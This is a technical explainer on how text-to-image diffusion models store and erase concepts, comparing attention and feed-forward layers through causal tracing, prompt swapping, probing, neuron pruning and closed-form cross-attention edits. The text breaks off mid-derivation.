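# Where text-to-image diffusion models store concepts: attention layers, feed-forward layers and the evidence from neuron pruning

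## What are the parts of a diffusion model, and what would it mean for one of them to store a concept?

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of several dozen steps, guided by the prompt. Such models can draw most things that people can name, such as a parachute, a church, the style of Van Gogh or a naked body. Each of these is a concept, meaning anything a user can name in a prompt and a viewer can recognise in the image.

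A diffusion model stores what it has learned about a concept in its weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers disagree about which weights. One line of work traces and edits concepts in the attention layers, where the text enters the network. *ConceptPrune* (Chavhan, Li and Hospedales, 2025) instead zeroed a small share of the weights in the feed-forward layers, which never receive the text directly. This largely removed the targeted concepts from the pictures.

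Where a concept is stored matters to developers who publish a model's weights and may want to stop it from producing sexual images or copies of an artist's style. Users can remove a filter that sits outside the model, so the developer has to edit the weights themselves. If an edit only breaks the link between certain words and a concept, other words may still produce it, which removing the underlying information would prevent. An edit can also affect related concepts, because they may depend on the same weights.

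### From prompt to picture

Much of this research uses Stable Diffusion 1.x, a family of openly released models whose design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Suppose the prompt is "a church in Van Gogh style".

A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), pads the list to 77 entries and returns a vector of 768 numbers for each. The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Hugging Face's model card *stable diffusion v1 1* describes this encoder as fixed and pretrained, so it did not change while the rest of the model was trained.

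The denoiser works on a latent, a compressed image of 64 × 64 cells with four numbers in each, rather than on pixels. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 numbers and its latent has 16,384, or 48 times fewer. Generation begins with a latent full of random numbers, called noise.

The denoiser then goes to work. During training it sees a real image's latent $z_0$ mixed with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

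$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon ,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the timestep $t$ grows, so that a high $t$ means nearly pure noise. Its task is to predict the noise from the mixture, the timestep and the encoded prompt $c$. Training minimises the average of $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$. To make a new image, a sampler runs the process backwards: it asks the denoiser for the noise, subtracts part of it, and repeats, often 50 times. "Early" steps are the ones close to pure noise.

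At each step the sampler in fact consults the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, write this guidance as

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big).$$

An edit that changes only how the network processes the words "Van Gogh" barely changes the prediction it makes without a prompt, whereas setting weights in a feed-forward layer to zero removes them from the calculation of both predictions, with and without the prompt.

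After the last step, a decoder expands the finished latent into pixels. It supplies fine texture for any image but has no access to the prompt. CLIP's vector for "Van Gogh" indicates to the denoiser that the prompt mentions him, and may also encode a good deal about what kind of painter he was, but CLIP doesn't generate images. The ability to turn that vector into swirling brushwork must therefore sit mostly in the denoiser, which in Stable Diffusion 1.x is a U-Net.

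### Inside one transformer block

A U-Net shrinks its input to coarser and coarser grids and then enlarges it again, reusing copies of the finer grids from the shrinking stage. It does much of this with convolutions, which mix neighbouring cells. Sixteen transformer blocks sit between the convolutions. Each block treats the current grid as a list of positions, with one vector $z$ of width $d$ per position, and applies a self-attention layer, a cross-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so information from earlier layers persists unless something cancels it.

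In self-attention the positions read from one another. Every position computes a query $q = W_Q z$, and every position also offers a key $k_j = W_K z_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V z_j$. The layer compares the query with all the keys and returns a weighted average of the values:

$$a_j = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j .$$

The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The network does this computation in eight parallel heads, each using its own slice of the vectors, $d_h$ wide, and a matrix $W_O$ recombines the results. Self-attention lets one half of the church match the other half.

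Cross-attention uses the same formula with one change, which is that the keys and values come from the text. For a token with text vector $c_j$,

$$q = W_Q z, \qquad k_j = W_K c_j, \qquad v_j = W_V c_j .$$

A position where the tower is forming may put most of its weight on the token "church" and so receive that token's value vector. A word's key determines which positions attend to it, and its value determines what they receive. Since $c_j$ does not depend on the image or the timestep, the keys and values for a given prompt are the same at all 50 steps. A researcher can therefore calculate how a new $W_V$ would change the values for "Van Gogh" without generating an image. This makes it convenient to edit these layers in closed form, by solving an equation for the new weights.

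Text enters the U-Net only through cross-attention. If all 16 cross-attention layers output zero, the prompt could not affect the image. The rest of the network receives information about the prompt only through what cross-attention has already added to the position vectors.

The feed-forward layer comes last. It handles each position separately:

$$h = (W_a z)\odot \mathrm{GELU}(W_b z), \qquad y = W_2\, h .$$

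The first matrix stacks $W_a$ and $W_b$, each of which maps $d$ numbers to $4d$. The sign $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns strongly negative ones into nearly zero, so the $W_b$ half acts as a gate on the $W_a$ half. This arrangement is called GEGLU. Chavhan and colleagues shorten it to $h=\sigma(W_1 z)$, which covers both halves.

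Each of the $4d$ entries of $h$ is a hidden unit, usually called a "neuron". The output is $y=\sum_j h_j\,W_2[:,j]$, so column $j$ of the second matrix is a fixed direction that the layer adds to the position vector in proportion to the activity of hidden unit $j$. Unlike a cross-attention value, that activity depends on the image so far, the timestep and, indirectly, the prompt, so computing it requires running the denoiser.

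Rombach and colleagues list the feed-forward layer between the two attention layers, but Chavhan and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion with the feed-forward layer after cross-attention, which matches the released code. So in the released model, even the first feed-forward layer works on vectors to which cross-attention has just added information from the text.

### How large the layers are

The U-Net's configuration file on Hugging Face lists widths of 320, 640 and 1280 and a text width of 768. The shrinking half has two transformer blocks at each width, the middle has one at 1280, and the enlarging half has three at each width, for a total of five blocks of width 320, five of 640 and six of 1280. In a block of width $d$, the second feed-forward matrix maps $4d$ numbers to $d$, so it holds $4d^2$ weights. The cross-attention key and value matrices each map 768 numbers to $d$, so each holds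 $768d$ weights.

| Width | Blocks | Second feed-forward matrices | Value matrices | Keys and values together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 5 | 5 × 409,600 = 2,048,000 | 5 × 245,760 = 1,228,800 | 2,457,600 |
| 640 | 5 | 5 × 1,638,400 = 8,192,000 | 5 × 491,520 = 2,457,600 | 4,915,200 |
| 1280 | 6 | 6 × 6,553,600 = 39,321,600 | 6 × 983,040 = 5,898,240 | 11,796,480 |
| All | 16 | 49,561,600 | 9,584,640 | 19,169,280 |

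The second feed-forward matrices hold about 49.6 million weights, the value matrices about 9.6 million, and the key and value matrices together about 19.2 million. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the last figure, reporting that a closed-form method that rewrites the keys and values changes 19.17 million parameters in 32 matrices.

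The whole U-Net has 859,520,964 parameters, according to Hugging Face's *sd v1 5 unet*. The second feed-forward matrices make up 5.8% of these, and the cross-attention keys and values make up 2.2%. The 16 transformer blocks contain roughly 267 million parameters in total, under a third of the network, and most of the rest are in convolutions.

Any comparison between layers depends on the size of their matrices and on what is counted as a neuron. The second feed-forward matrices are five times as large as the value matrices, so a method that selects the same percentage of weights from each will select five times as many from the feed-forward layers, whatever the concept. The 16 feed-forward layers have 49,920 hidden units in total, but ConceptPrune counts single entries of the second matrix, which it calls weight neurons, and there are 49.6 million of them.

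### Four things "stored here" can mean

Researchers write that a layer stores a concept, encodes it, or is responsible for it. Li and colleagues define concept localization as finding the components "associated with forming and transforming representations of the target concept", a description that could fit nearly every layer between the prompt and the picture. At least four separate claims hide in this vocabulary:

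1. The concept can be read from this layer.
2. Changing this layer controls the concept.
3. Removing part of this layer deletes the concept.
4. This layer holds the information, and the others only pass it on.

To test whether a concept is readable, an experimenter records the layer's activations for many prompts with and without the concept, trains a small classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on new prompts. This test is easy to pass. The words "Van Gogh" already make the text vectors differ, so the classifier will probably succeed on any layer downstream of cross-attention. A harder version would train the classifier on prompts that name the painter and test it on prompts that name only his paintings. Even then, the model may not use the signal that the classifier detects.

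To test whether a layer controls a concept, the experimenter changes the layer's input or operation and checks how the picture changes. Basu and colleagues give most cross-attention layers a prompt that names an artist, and give a few adjacent layers a prompt that asks only for a painting. If the artist's style disappears, those few layers control it. The experiment establishes control, although Basu and colleagues present it as a search for the layers where knowledge of the style "is stored". Causal tracing, an older technique, instead damages the input, restores one internal activation and measures how much of the original image returns.

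The prompt reaches the U-Net only through its 16 cross-attention layers, so replacing it in all of them with one that omits the artist's name must remove the artist's style. The interesting finding is how few of these layers need the replacement for the style to disappear.

In a deletion test, researchers set some of the model's weights to zero and check whether it still draws the concept when asked, and whether it still draws everything else. The result means little unless they also try deleting the same number of random weights in the same layer, and the same number in other layers, because a fragile network may lose the concept after almost any damage. A successful deletion shows that the model needs those weights to draw the concept from an ordinary prompt. It does not show that they store the concept's appearance, since they may only help the model use information stored elsewhere.

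When most people say a layer "stores" a concept, they mean that it holds the information needed to draw it. This is the hardest claim to test, because removing the layer can make the concept disappear whether the layer held that information or only passed it on. One approach is to try to recover the concept after the removal, using different words, text vectors optimised for the purpose, a specially chosen starting noise, or brief retraining on a few examples. If the concept comes back easily, much of the information probably survived elsewhere. The converse experiment would be to copy only that layer into a matching model whose training images never included Van Gogh, and see whether his brushwork appears. This would need a second full training run, and a failure would be ambiguous, since layers trained together depend on how the others represent information.

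There may also be no layer that satisfies this last claim. A value matrix might turn the name "Van Gogh" into a direction, several feed-forward layers might turn that direction into colours and brushstrokes, and self-attention might spread them across the image. There would then be no short answer to where Van Gogh is stored, even though experiments on control and deletion would still give repeatable results.

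### How researchers measure erasure

Concept erasure means changing a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. To evaluate it, researchers have to test both whether the concept is gone and whether the rest of the model still works.

The erasure rate addresses the target. Generate $n$ images from prompts that ask for the concept, let a detector return $s(x_i)=1$ when it finds the concept and 0 when it does not, and compute

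$$\mathrm{ER} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i).$$

Li and colleagues use three detectors for their six main concepts. An image counts as nude if the program NudeNet finds an exposed body part with a score above 0.45, and their list of body parts includes feet and armpits. It counts as a Van Gogh if that label is among an artist classifier's top ten guesses. An object counts as present if ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, ranks the correct class first. The test for erasing a style is stricter than the test for erasing an object, because a style must drop out of the top ten, while a church counts as erased if the classifier's first guess is a monastery.

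The erasure rate can also be above zero for a model that hasn't been edited. Li and colleagues kept only prompts for which the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 had shown the concept in all five images, yet that model still had a mean erasure rate of 14.17% on the test. Its rate was 0% for Van Gogh and 32% for tench, a fish, so an edited model with a rate of 40% on tench has improved on the unedited one by only 8 percentage points.

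Classifier accuracy on an erased class is the complement of the erasure rate, so an accuracy of 6% equals an erasure rate of 94%, and results from different papers can be roughly compared. Chavhan and colleagues generated 500 images for each of ten object classes and labelled them with ResNet-50. Accuracy should fall on the erased class and stay high on the nine preserved classes. For ConceptPrune on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the results of Chavhan and colleagues and Li and colleagues differ by at most half a percentage point on parachute, tench and garbage truck. On church, the accuracy Chavhan and colleagues reported corresponds to an erasure rate of 94%, while Li and colleagues measured 76%. The two teams used different prompts, which may account for the gap.

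Nudity results often use another unit, the percentage reduction from the original model's count. Chavhan and colleagues ran 4,703 risky prompts; the original model produced nudity for 796 of them and the pruned model for 47. They report a reduction of 94.1%, which is 749 out of 796. Measured as the share of all prompts that produced no nudity, the erasure rate would be 99.0% for the pruned model and 83.1% for the original.

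The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which Li and colleagues multiply by 100. An edited model should score low on prompts for the erased concept and high on ordinary captions. Chavhan and colleagues call this measure "CLIP Similarity" and use "CLIP Score" for a stricter measure of their own, which penalises an edited model whenever its image fits the prompt better than the original model's image did. Below, "CLIP score" means the ordinary measure.

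The CLIP score's absolute value depends on the set-up. For the unedited model, Li and colleagues report 25.75 on 200 everyday captions, while Chavhan and colleagues report 31.3 on a much larger set, with a slightly different version of Stable Diffusion. Only differences within one paper mean much. Li and colleagues' scoring is also somewhat circular, because they use CLIP ViT-L/14, the same network that supplies Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

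The CLIP score helps expose false successes. Li and colleagues tested SAeUron, an erasure method built on sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features). It erased all six concepts at a rate of 100%, but its CLIP score on everyday captions fell to 14.07. After it erased Van Gogh, the model more or less stopped producing recognizable objects, and the detector found none of the ordinary ones it should have kept, such as apples and dogs.

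FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares whole collections of images and needs no prompts. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a feature vector. One then takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these vectors for real images ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better. Rombach and colleagues computed it for text-to-image models against 30,000 pictures from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and papers on erasure have continued to do the same. In the comparison by Chavhan and colleagues, the original Stable Diffusion has an FID of 14.5, and the models from which various methods had erased an artist's style range from 14.7 to 20.9. A rise to 20.9 suggests general damage. If erasing Van Gogh also erased one similar painter,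 the FID would barely change, because everyday photographs contain few paintings by either. Detecting that loss requires prompting the model with the other painter's name.

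## What do tracing and probing experiments say about attention layers?

Causal tracing, which involves damaging a model's input and then restoring one internal activation, came to diffusion models from research on language models. Kevin Meng and colleagues had used it to trace facts in language models to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They found that many scattered layers in the U-Net could bring a concept back, but in the text encoder the only layer that could was an attention layer.

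### Restoring one layer at a time

The method compares three runs. In the clean run, the model gets a prompt such as "airplane in the style of van gogh". In the corrupted run, the experimenters add Gaussian noise to the word embeddings of "van gogh", so that the picture no longer follows that part of the prompt. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, but at every timestep the experimenters replace the activation of a single layer $a_i$ with the one it had in the clean run. If Van Gogh's style returns, they count the layer as causal for style.

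They score each layer by its average indirect effect,

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_i) = \big|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x^{\text{restored}}(a_i),\,c) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x^{\text{corrupted}},\,c)\,\big| ,$$

where $c$ is the original caption. The corrupted image is the same whichever layer they restore, so in practice they rank layers by the CLIP score of the restored image alone. To decide how high a score is high enough, they took ten prompts for each attribute and asked people whether each restored image matched its caption. They then took the layers that passed on all ten prompts and used the lowest average score among them as the threshold. Ten prompts are a small basis for this, and how scattered the knowledge looks depends on where the threshold falls.

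The main experiment used 168 prompts for an object in a place, 560 for an object in one of seven styles, 560 for an object in one of seven colours, and 56 for an animal and an action. Basu and colleagues also wrote prompts about viewpoint and the number of objects, but left these out because the unedited model often got them wrong.

They traced 70 layers of the U-Net. Their text mentions only attention layers and residual blocks (the convolutions that sit between transformer blocks), but the list in their appendix also includes all 16 feed-forward layers. The experiment could therefore have pointed to feed-forward layers, as it had in language models, and for colour it did point to one. These are some of the layers they illustrate:

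| Attribute | Restoring this layer brought it back | Restoring this layer mostly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A residual block of width 640 in the shrinking half | Cross-attention in the first transformer block |
| Style | Self-attention in the first transformer block | Cross-attention in the last transformer block of the shrinking half |
| Colour | Feed-forward layer in the first transformer block of width 640 | Feed-forward layer in the middle block |
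| Action | Cross-attention in the middle block | Cross-attention in the last transformer block of the shrinking half |

The upsampling half of the U-Net had more causal layers than the rest. Basu and colleagues conclude that much of the knowledge is stored in residual blocks and self-attention layers. They also conclude that cross-attention layers are not causally important, but this is too strong, because their own results include a cross-attention layer that is causal for actions.

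The result for style is puzzling because the first self-attention layer comes before the first cross-attention layer, so at any given timestep it works on vectors that have not yet received anything from the prompt. Its only information about Van Gogh comes from the half-finished picture, which earlier timesteps have already moved toward his style. Copying the layer's clean activations into the corrupted run therefore copies information about a picture that already has some of that style. The layer can produce this result without storing anything about Van Gogh in its weights, as long as its activations represent the brushwork well enough for later layers to continue it.

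The comparison may also have favored residual blocks. The appendix uses the layer names of Diffusers, a widely used software library. In Diffusers, a residual block's output includes its input, whereas the output of an attention or feed-forward layer is only what that layer adds. If the experimenters copied these outputs as the library returns them, restoring a residual block also restored nearly everything that earlier layers had computed at that timestep, while restoring a feed-forward layer restored only one of dozens of contributions.

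Another test fits this explanation. Basu and colleagues replaced the whole encoded prompt with noise at every cross-attention layer after the layer they restored. In their example images, restoring a residual block still brought the requested object back. They correctly infer that the model can bypass the text completely once certain activations are in place, but one would expect this if the block's output already contained the object. Tracing of this kind finds activations that carry a concept, but it doesn't show whether the layer that produced them contributed the concept or received it from elsewhere.

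### One layer in the text encoder

Tracing gave a much sharper result in the text encoder, which has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Basu and colleagues corrupted the subject of the prompt as before and restored the encoder's layers one at a time. Only the first self-attention layer brought the concept back, and only at the last token of the subject, which is the end of the name in "van gogh". Tokens in this encoder can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the last token of a name is the first position where the whole name is available.

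The same layer was causal for objects, styles, colours and actions, and also in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a larger version of CLIP. Basu and colleagues edited the encoder's self-attention layers in turn and found that only edits to this layer changed the pictures as intended. They built an editing method on it.

This encoder layer does the same job for giraffes, the colour pink and Salvador Dalí as it does for Van Gogh, so it is probably combining words into names rather than storing what each of them looks like. Basu and colleagues note that editing the encoder leaves the concepts in the U-Net, where an optimised prompt could still reach them.

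The result also depends on the text encoder. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found that causal tracing could not locate knowledge in two newer models, SDXL and DeepFloyd. SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, uses two text encoders, and DeepFloyd uses T5, a language model trained only on text. Neither uses the single CLIP encoder in which tracing had worked well.

### Giving different layers different prompts

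Their replacement is the prompt-swapping experiment from the previous section, which they call LocoGen. Suppose $c$ is the encoding of the original prompt and $c'$ the encoding of a different one. LocoGen picks $m$ adjacent cross-attention layers, starting at layer $l$, and computes

$$k_j = W_K c'_j,\quad v_j = W_V c'_j \quad \text{in layers } l,\dots,l+m-1,$$

while all other layers go on using $c$. The experimenters then move this window through the network and generate images at each position.

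For styles and objects, the second prompt omits the concept, and the researchers look for the window at which the images least match the original prompt. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, the second prompt supplies a different answer, and they look for the window at which that answer appears in the image.

Each attribute responded to a small window of cross-attention layers. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 16 such layers, two adjacent layers were enough, starting at layer 6 for objects and facts and at layer 8 for style. In SDXL, which has 70, the window started at layer 15 for objects and at layer 45 for style and facts. The location differed by attribute, as it did in causal tracing, but here each attribute responded to a short stretch of layers that it shared with at most one other attribute.

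This result is compatible with the earlier finding that most cross-attention layers are not causal, because the two experiments test different things. Tracing tests whether repairing one layer is enough to bring the concept back while all the others still receive a corrupted name. LocoGen tests whether the concept survives when two layers no longer receive the name but the other 14 still do. A pair of layers can therefore be necessary for Van Gogh's style even if neither layer is sufficient to produce it.

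LocoGen also avoids the main weakness of tracing because it copies nothing from another run, so it cannot carry over a partly generated image in Van Gogh's style. When his style disappears even though 14 layers still receive his name, this shows that those layers do not produce the style on their own.

Swapping the prompt at cross-attention layers cannot identify a feed-forward layer as the place where a concept is stored, because only cross-attention layers receive the prompt. For example, the value matrix at layer 8 might turn the name "Van Gogh" into a detailed description of his brushwork, or it might only pass on a short signal meaning "Van Gogh", which the next feed-forward layer uses to supply the brushwork. In either case, swapping the prompt at layer 8 would remove the style and lower the CLIP score by the same amount.

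LocoGen therefore finds where the text controls an attribute. Comparing attention with feed-forward layers requires intervening on both. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) does this in a newer transformer-based model by swapping the outputs of individual components between two image generations.

### Choices that the prompt leaves open

Prompt swapping also requires a prompt that names the concept, or at least could name it, but much of what appears in a picture isn't specified in the prompt. A user who asks for "a photo of a person" gets a man or a woman of a particular age and hair colour, though the prompt specifies none of these. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for the layers that determine such details.

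They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 general prompts such as "portrait photo of a person", generated a large set of images, and recorded the activations of each layer at each timestep. An external classifier then labelled the finished images, for instance as male or female. For every combination of layer $l$ and timestep $t$, they trained a linear probe (a logistic regression) to predict the label from the recorded activation $H_{l,t}$. High accuracy means that the two outcomes are already easy to tell apart at that layer and timestep. Some outcomes were too rare in the images from general prompts, which showed few old people, for example, so they added prompts such as "a person with gray hair".

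The probes used activations averaged over all image positions, mostly to save memory. For about 3,000 samples, keeping every position would have taken some 183 GB for a single layer, compared with 0.2 GB for the averages. When Zaleska and colleagues used ten randomly chosen positions instead of the average, the later steering results got slightly worse.

Probes trained after self-attention layers were generally more accurate than those trained after cross-attention layers, and both were most accurate near the middle of the U-Net. Accuracy rose after the first timesteps. Zaleska and colleagues suggest that the choice begins in the random starting noise, where one region may happen to make a certain hairstyle more likely and another may do the same for lipstick. They think self-attention then lets these regions influence each other until the picture shows one coherent person.

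That account is plausible, but cross-attention was at a disadvantage in this test. For a fixed prompt, its value vectors are the same in every image, so its output can differ between a picture of a man and a picture of a woman only because the image positions distribute their attention differently over the same words. Self-attention computes its values from the picture, so its output can reflect far more of the picture's content. That output should therefore reveal the person's gender more clearly, even if another layer determined it.

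### Steering the choice

Readable information need not be information that the model uses, so Zaleska and colleagues also intervened. A trained probe has a weight vector $\hat w_{l,t}$ that points from one outcome toward the other. They scaled it to length one and added it to the activation during generation:

$$H'_{l,t} = H_{l,t} + \alpha\,\frac{\hat w_{l,t}}{\|\hat w_{l,t}\|_2}.$$

The sign of $\alpha$ sets the direction of the change, and its size sets the strength. The researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for each attribute, applied it only to the prediction made with the prompt, and started after 15 timesteps, when the probes had become reliable. They used only two to four self-attention layers for each change. The four for gender were the one in the middle block and the next three.

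The purpose was to make the model's output less skewed. For each batch of images they picked one of the possible outcomes at random, with equal chances, and steered toward it. They measured the remaining skew with the fairness discrepancy, which is the distance between the intended proportions $\bar p$ and the actual proportions $p$:

$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\bar p - p\|_2 .$$

For two genders and an intended even split, a ratio of 90 to 10 gives a score of $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.57$. The unedited model scored 0.564 on gender, so it was about that lopsided. Steering lowered the score to 0.087, or roughly 56 to 44.

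DiffLens, an earlier method, had an even lower discrepancy on gender, at 0.046, or about 53 to 47. Its discrepancy was also lower on age (0.049 against 0.133) but higher on race (0.401 against 0.266), where a third method reached 0.175. Zaleska and colleagues did not have the lowest discrepancy on any of the three attributes, but they claim the best balance because their images matched the prompts slightly better than those of all the earlier methods they compared. DiffLens uses a sparse autoencoder to steer the activations of the middle block. Since this also works, successful steering does not identify self-attention layers as the place where the model determines these attributes.

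A more direct comparison steers the same transformer blocks either after self-attention or after cross-attention. The team also fine-tuned the two kinds of layer, meaning that it retrained small additions to their weights on images that showed the desired outcome. These are the fairness discrepancies, where lower is better:

| Change to Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
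| None | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Fine-tuning self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

Steering works better in self-attention layers for all three attributes, and much better for gender and age. Fine-tuning works better there only for gender, and it left the model slightly more skewed on age than before. If the weights of these layers determined a person's age, altering them should have been an effective way to change it.

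The structure of the transformer block helps explain the difference. Both attention layers add their output to the same position vector, so steering after either layer changes nearly the same vector. The main remaining difference is the direction of the steering vector, which comes from the probe. The steering results therefore show that probes on self-attention find a better direction for "man" or "woman", but they are much weaker evidence about which layer's weights turn noise into a man or a woman.

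Prompt swapping may help identify which layers to fine-tune. Zaleska and colleagues swapped the prompt in one cross-attention layer at a time, then fine-tuned only the layers where this had the largest effect. The discrepancy fell to 0.515 for gender, 0.699 for age and 0.485 for race, slightly lower than the 0.542, 0.733 and 0.537 they got by fine-tuning randomly chosen cross-attention layers.

### Are open choices different from instructions?

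Zaleska and colleagues argue that the model uses separate mechanisms for following an instruction and for filling in details the prompt leaves out. To test this, they trained probes to distinguish images in which the model drew, for example, a woman without being asked from images whose prompts asked for one. On new examples, where guessing would be right half the time, the probes were right 62% of the time for "a man", 71% for "a woman" and 89% for "a younger person", but only 57% for "a sad person".

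These figures show that the activations differ, but not that the mechanisms are separate, because the prompts differ too. Cross-attention adds different information to the image features when the text contains the word "woman", and a probe could detect that difference even if the model then drew the woman in exactly the same way.

Another of their experiments points in the opposite direction. They trained one set of gender probes on general prompts and another on prompts that named the gender, then used each set to steer general prompts, with the same layers and strength. The discrepancy was 0.089 with the general probes and 0.087 with the explicit ones, so both corrected the skew about equally well, though the general probes changed the original images less. A direction learned from explicit instructions therefore also works on choices the model makes without them, which suggests that the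 two mechanisms have a good deal in common. This result would be surprising if they were as widely separated as the paper argues. The paper's main result of 0.087 also matches the run with probes from explicit prompts, including the image quality scores.

In a test on SDXL, the choice of layers strongly affected how well steering worked. The prompt "a photo of the USA president" usually produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden, and the team steered 100 such images toward Obama. Steering the 20 self-attention layers with the best probes succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with 51% for 20 randomly chosen layers. Steering all 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 91% but changed the rest of the picture much more. The 51% is partly explained by the fact that SDXL sometimes produces Obama for this prompt without steering.

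These experiments do not compare self-attention with feed-forward layers. The probing method would work on any layer, but for Stable Diffusion 1.5 Zaleska and colleagues report only probes after self-attention and after cross-attention. In a test on FLUX, a transformer-based model, they steered the output of whole blocks, which combines the contributions of attention and feed-forward layers. Their claim that the model makes its implicit choices in self-attention therefore rests on a comparison with cross-attention alone, whose values cannot vary with the picture. The feed-forward layer in each block receives the output of self-attention as part of its input, and may separate men from women at least as clearly. Fitting all the probes took about 14 minutes on a 288-core processor, so adding feed-forward layers to the comparison would take little computing time.

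## How does editing cross-attention weights change a concept?

Prompt swapping changes what a cross-attention layer receives while the model generates one image. Many early editing methods instead changed the layers' key and value matrices permanently. These edits can stop a prompt from producing a concept, but they probably mostly change what the model generates in response to certain words and leave it able to generate the concept.

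### Why editors chose these matrices

Some of the first evidence came from the opposite task, adding a concept. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, wanted to teach Stable Diffusion something new, such as a user's dog or a "moongate" (a circular gate), from as few as four pictures. They fine-tuned the whole U-Net on pictures of moongates and measured how far the weights $\theta_l$ of each layer had moved, relative to their original size:

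$$\Delta_l = \frac{\|\theta'_l-\theta_l\|}{\|\theta_l\|}.$$

They then averaged this over cross-attention layers, self-attention layers and everything else. Cross-attention layers make up only 5% of the parameters, but their average change was clearly the largest. Kumari and colleagues give the averages only in a chart, and say other sets of pictures produced similar ones. Because cross-attention layers changed most, their method, Custom Diffusion, trains only the key and value matrices in these layers, plus a new word for a personal concept such as the user's dog. It worked about as well as training the whole U-Net, and the file for a new concept was 75 MB, compared with 3 GB for a method that retrains everything.

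This shows where training changes the weights most when a model learns to produce new pictures for a new word. It is weaker evidence of where an existing concept is stored, since a model that can already draw walls, circles and gates may need little more than a new combination of them. The grouping also puts the feed-forward layers under "everything else" with the convolutions, so they could have changed a lot without raising the average much.

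Custom Diffusion could also alter concepts other than the one being trained, a side effect that recurs in later work. After training on moongates alone, the model drew something like a moongate for the prompt "photo of a moon". All words pass through the same key and value matrices, so a change made for one word can affect others. Kumari and colleagues largely prevented this by adding 200 ordinary images with similar captions to the training set.

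### Solving for the new weights

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023) showed in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the key and value matrices in cross-attention can be edited without any training. Their method, TIME, takes a source prompt such as "a pack of roses" and a destination prompt such as "a pack of blue roses", and edits the matrices so that the model draws blue roses for the first prompt too. They chose these matrices because keys and values depend only on the text.

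TIME pairs each token of the source prompt with the same token in the destination prompt. The token "blue" has no partner, so TIME discards it, but the text encoder has already mixed its meaning into the vector for "roses". Let $c_i$ be the source vector of a token and $c_i^*$ its destination vector. The value that the editor wants for $c_i$ is the one that the original matrix gives for $c_i^*$, so $v_i^*=W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$. The new value matrix $W$ minimises

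$$\sum_i \|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W-W^{\text{old}}\|_F^2 .$$

The first term pulls each source token toward its new value. The second term is the sum of the squared changes to the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. TIME solves the same problem for the keys.

With a single text vector $c$ to change, the solution is short enough to read:

$$W = W^{\text{old}} + \frac{(v^*-W^{\text{old}}c)\,c^{\top}}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}.$$

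The value of any other text vector $x$ then shifts in the same direction, by an amount proportional to $c\cdot x$, its overlap with the edited vector $c$. This is useful when an editor turns dogs green and wants "a puppy" to be green too, but it also makes "a cat" slightly green if the text encoder gives cats and dogs similar vectors.

Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each edit had five related prompts that should change and five neighbouring prompts that should not. They used CLIP to classify each image as closer to the source or the destination. The share of images that matched the destination rose from 10.5% to 88.1% for the edited prompts and from 12.3% to 69.0% for related prompts. For neighbouring prompts, the share of images that kept their usual appearance fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. Each edit took about 0.4 seconds.

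The penalty in TIME protects all directions equally, whether or not any word uses them. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, let the editor list the concepts to protect. Their method, UCE, has a set $E$ of text vectors to change and a set $P$ to preserve, and minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-v_i^*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2 .$$

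At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

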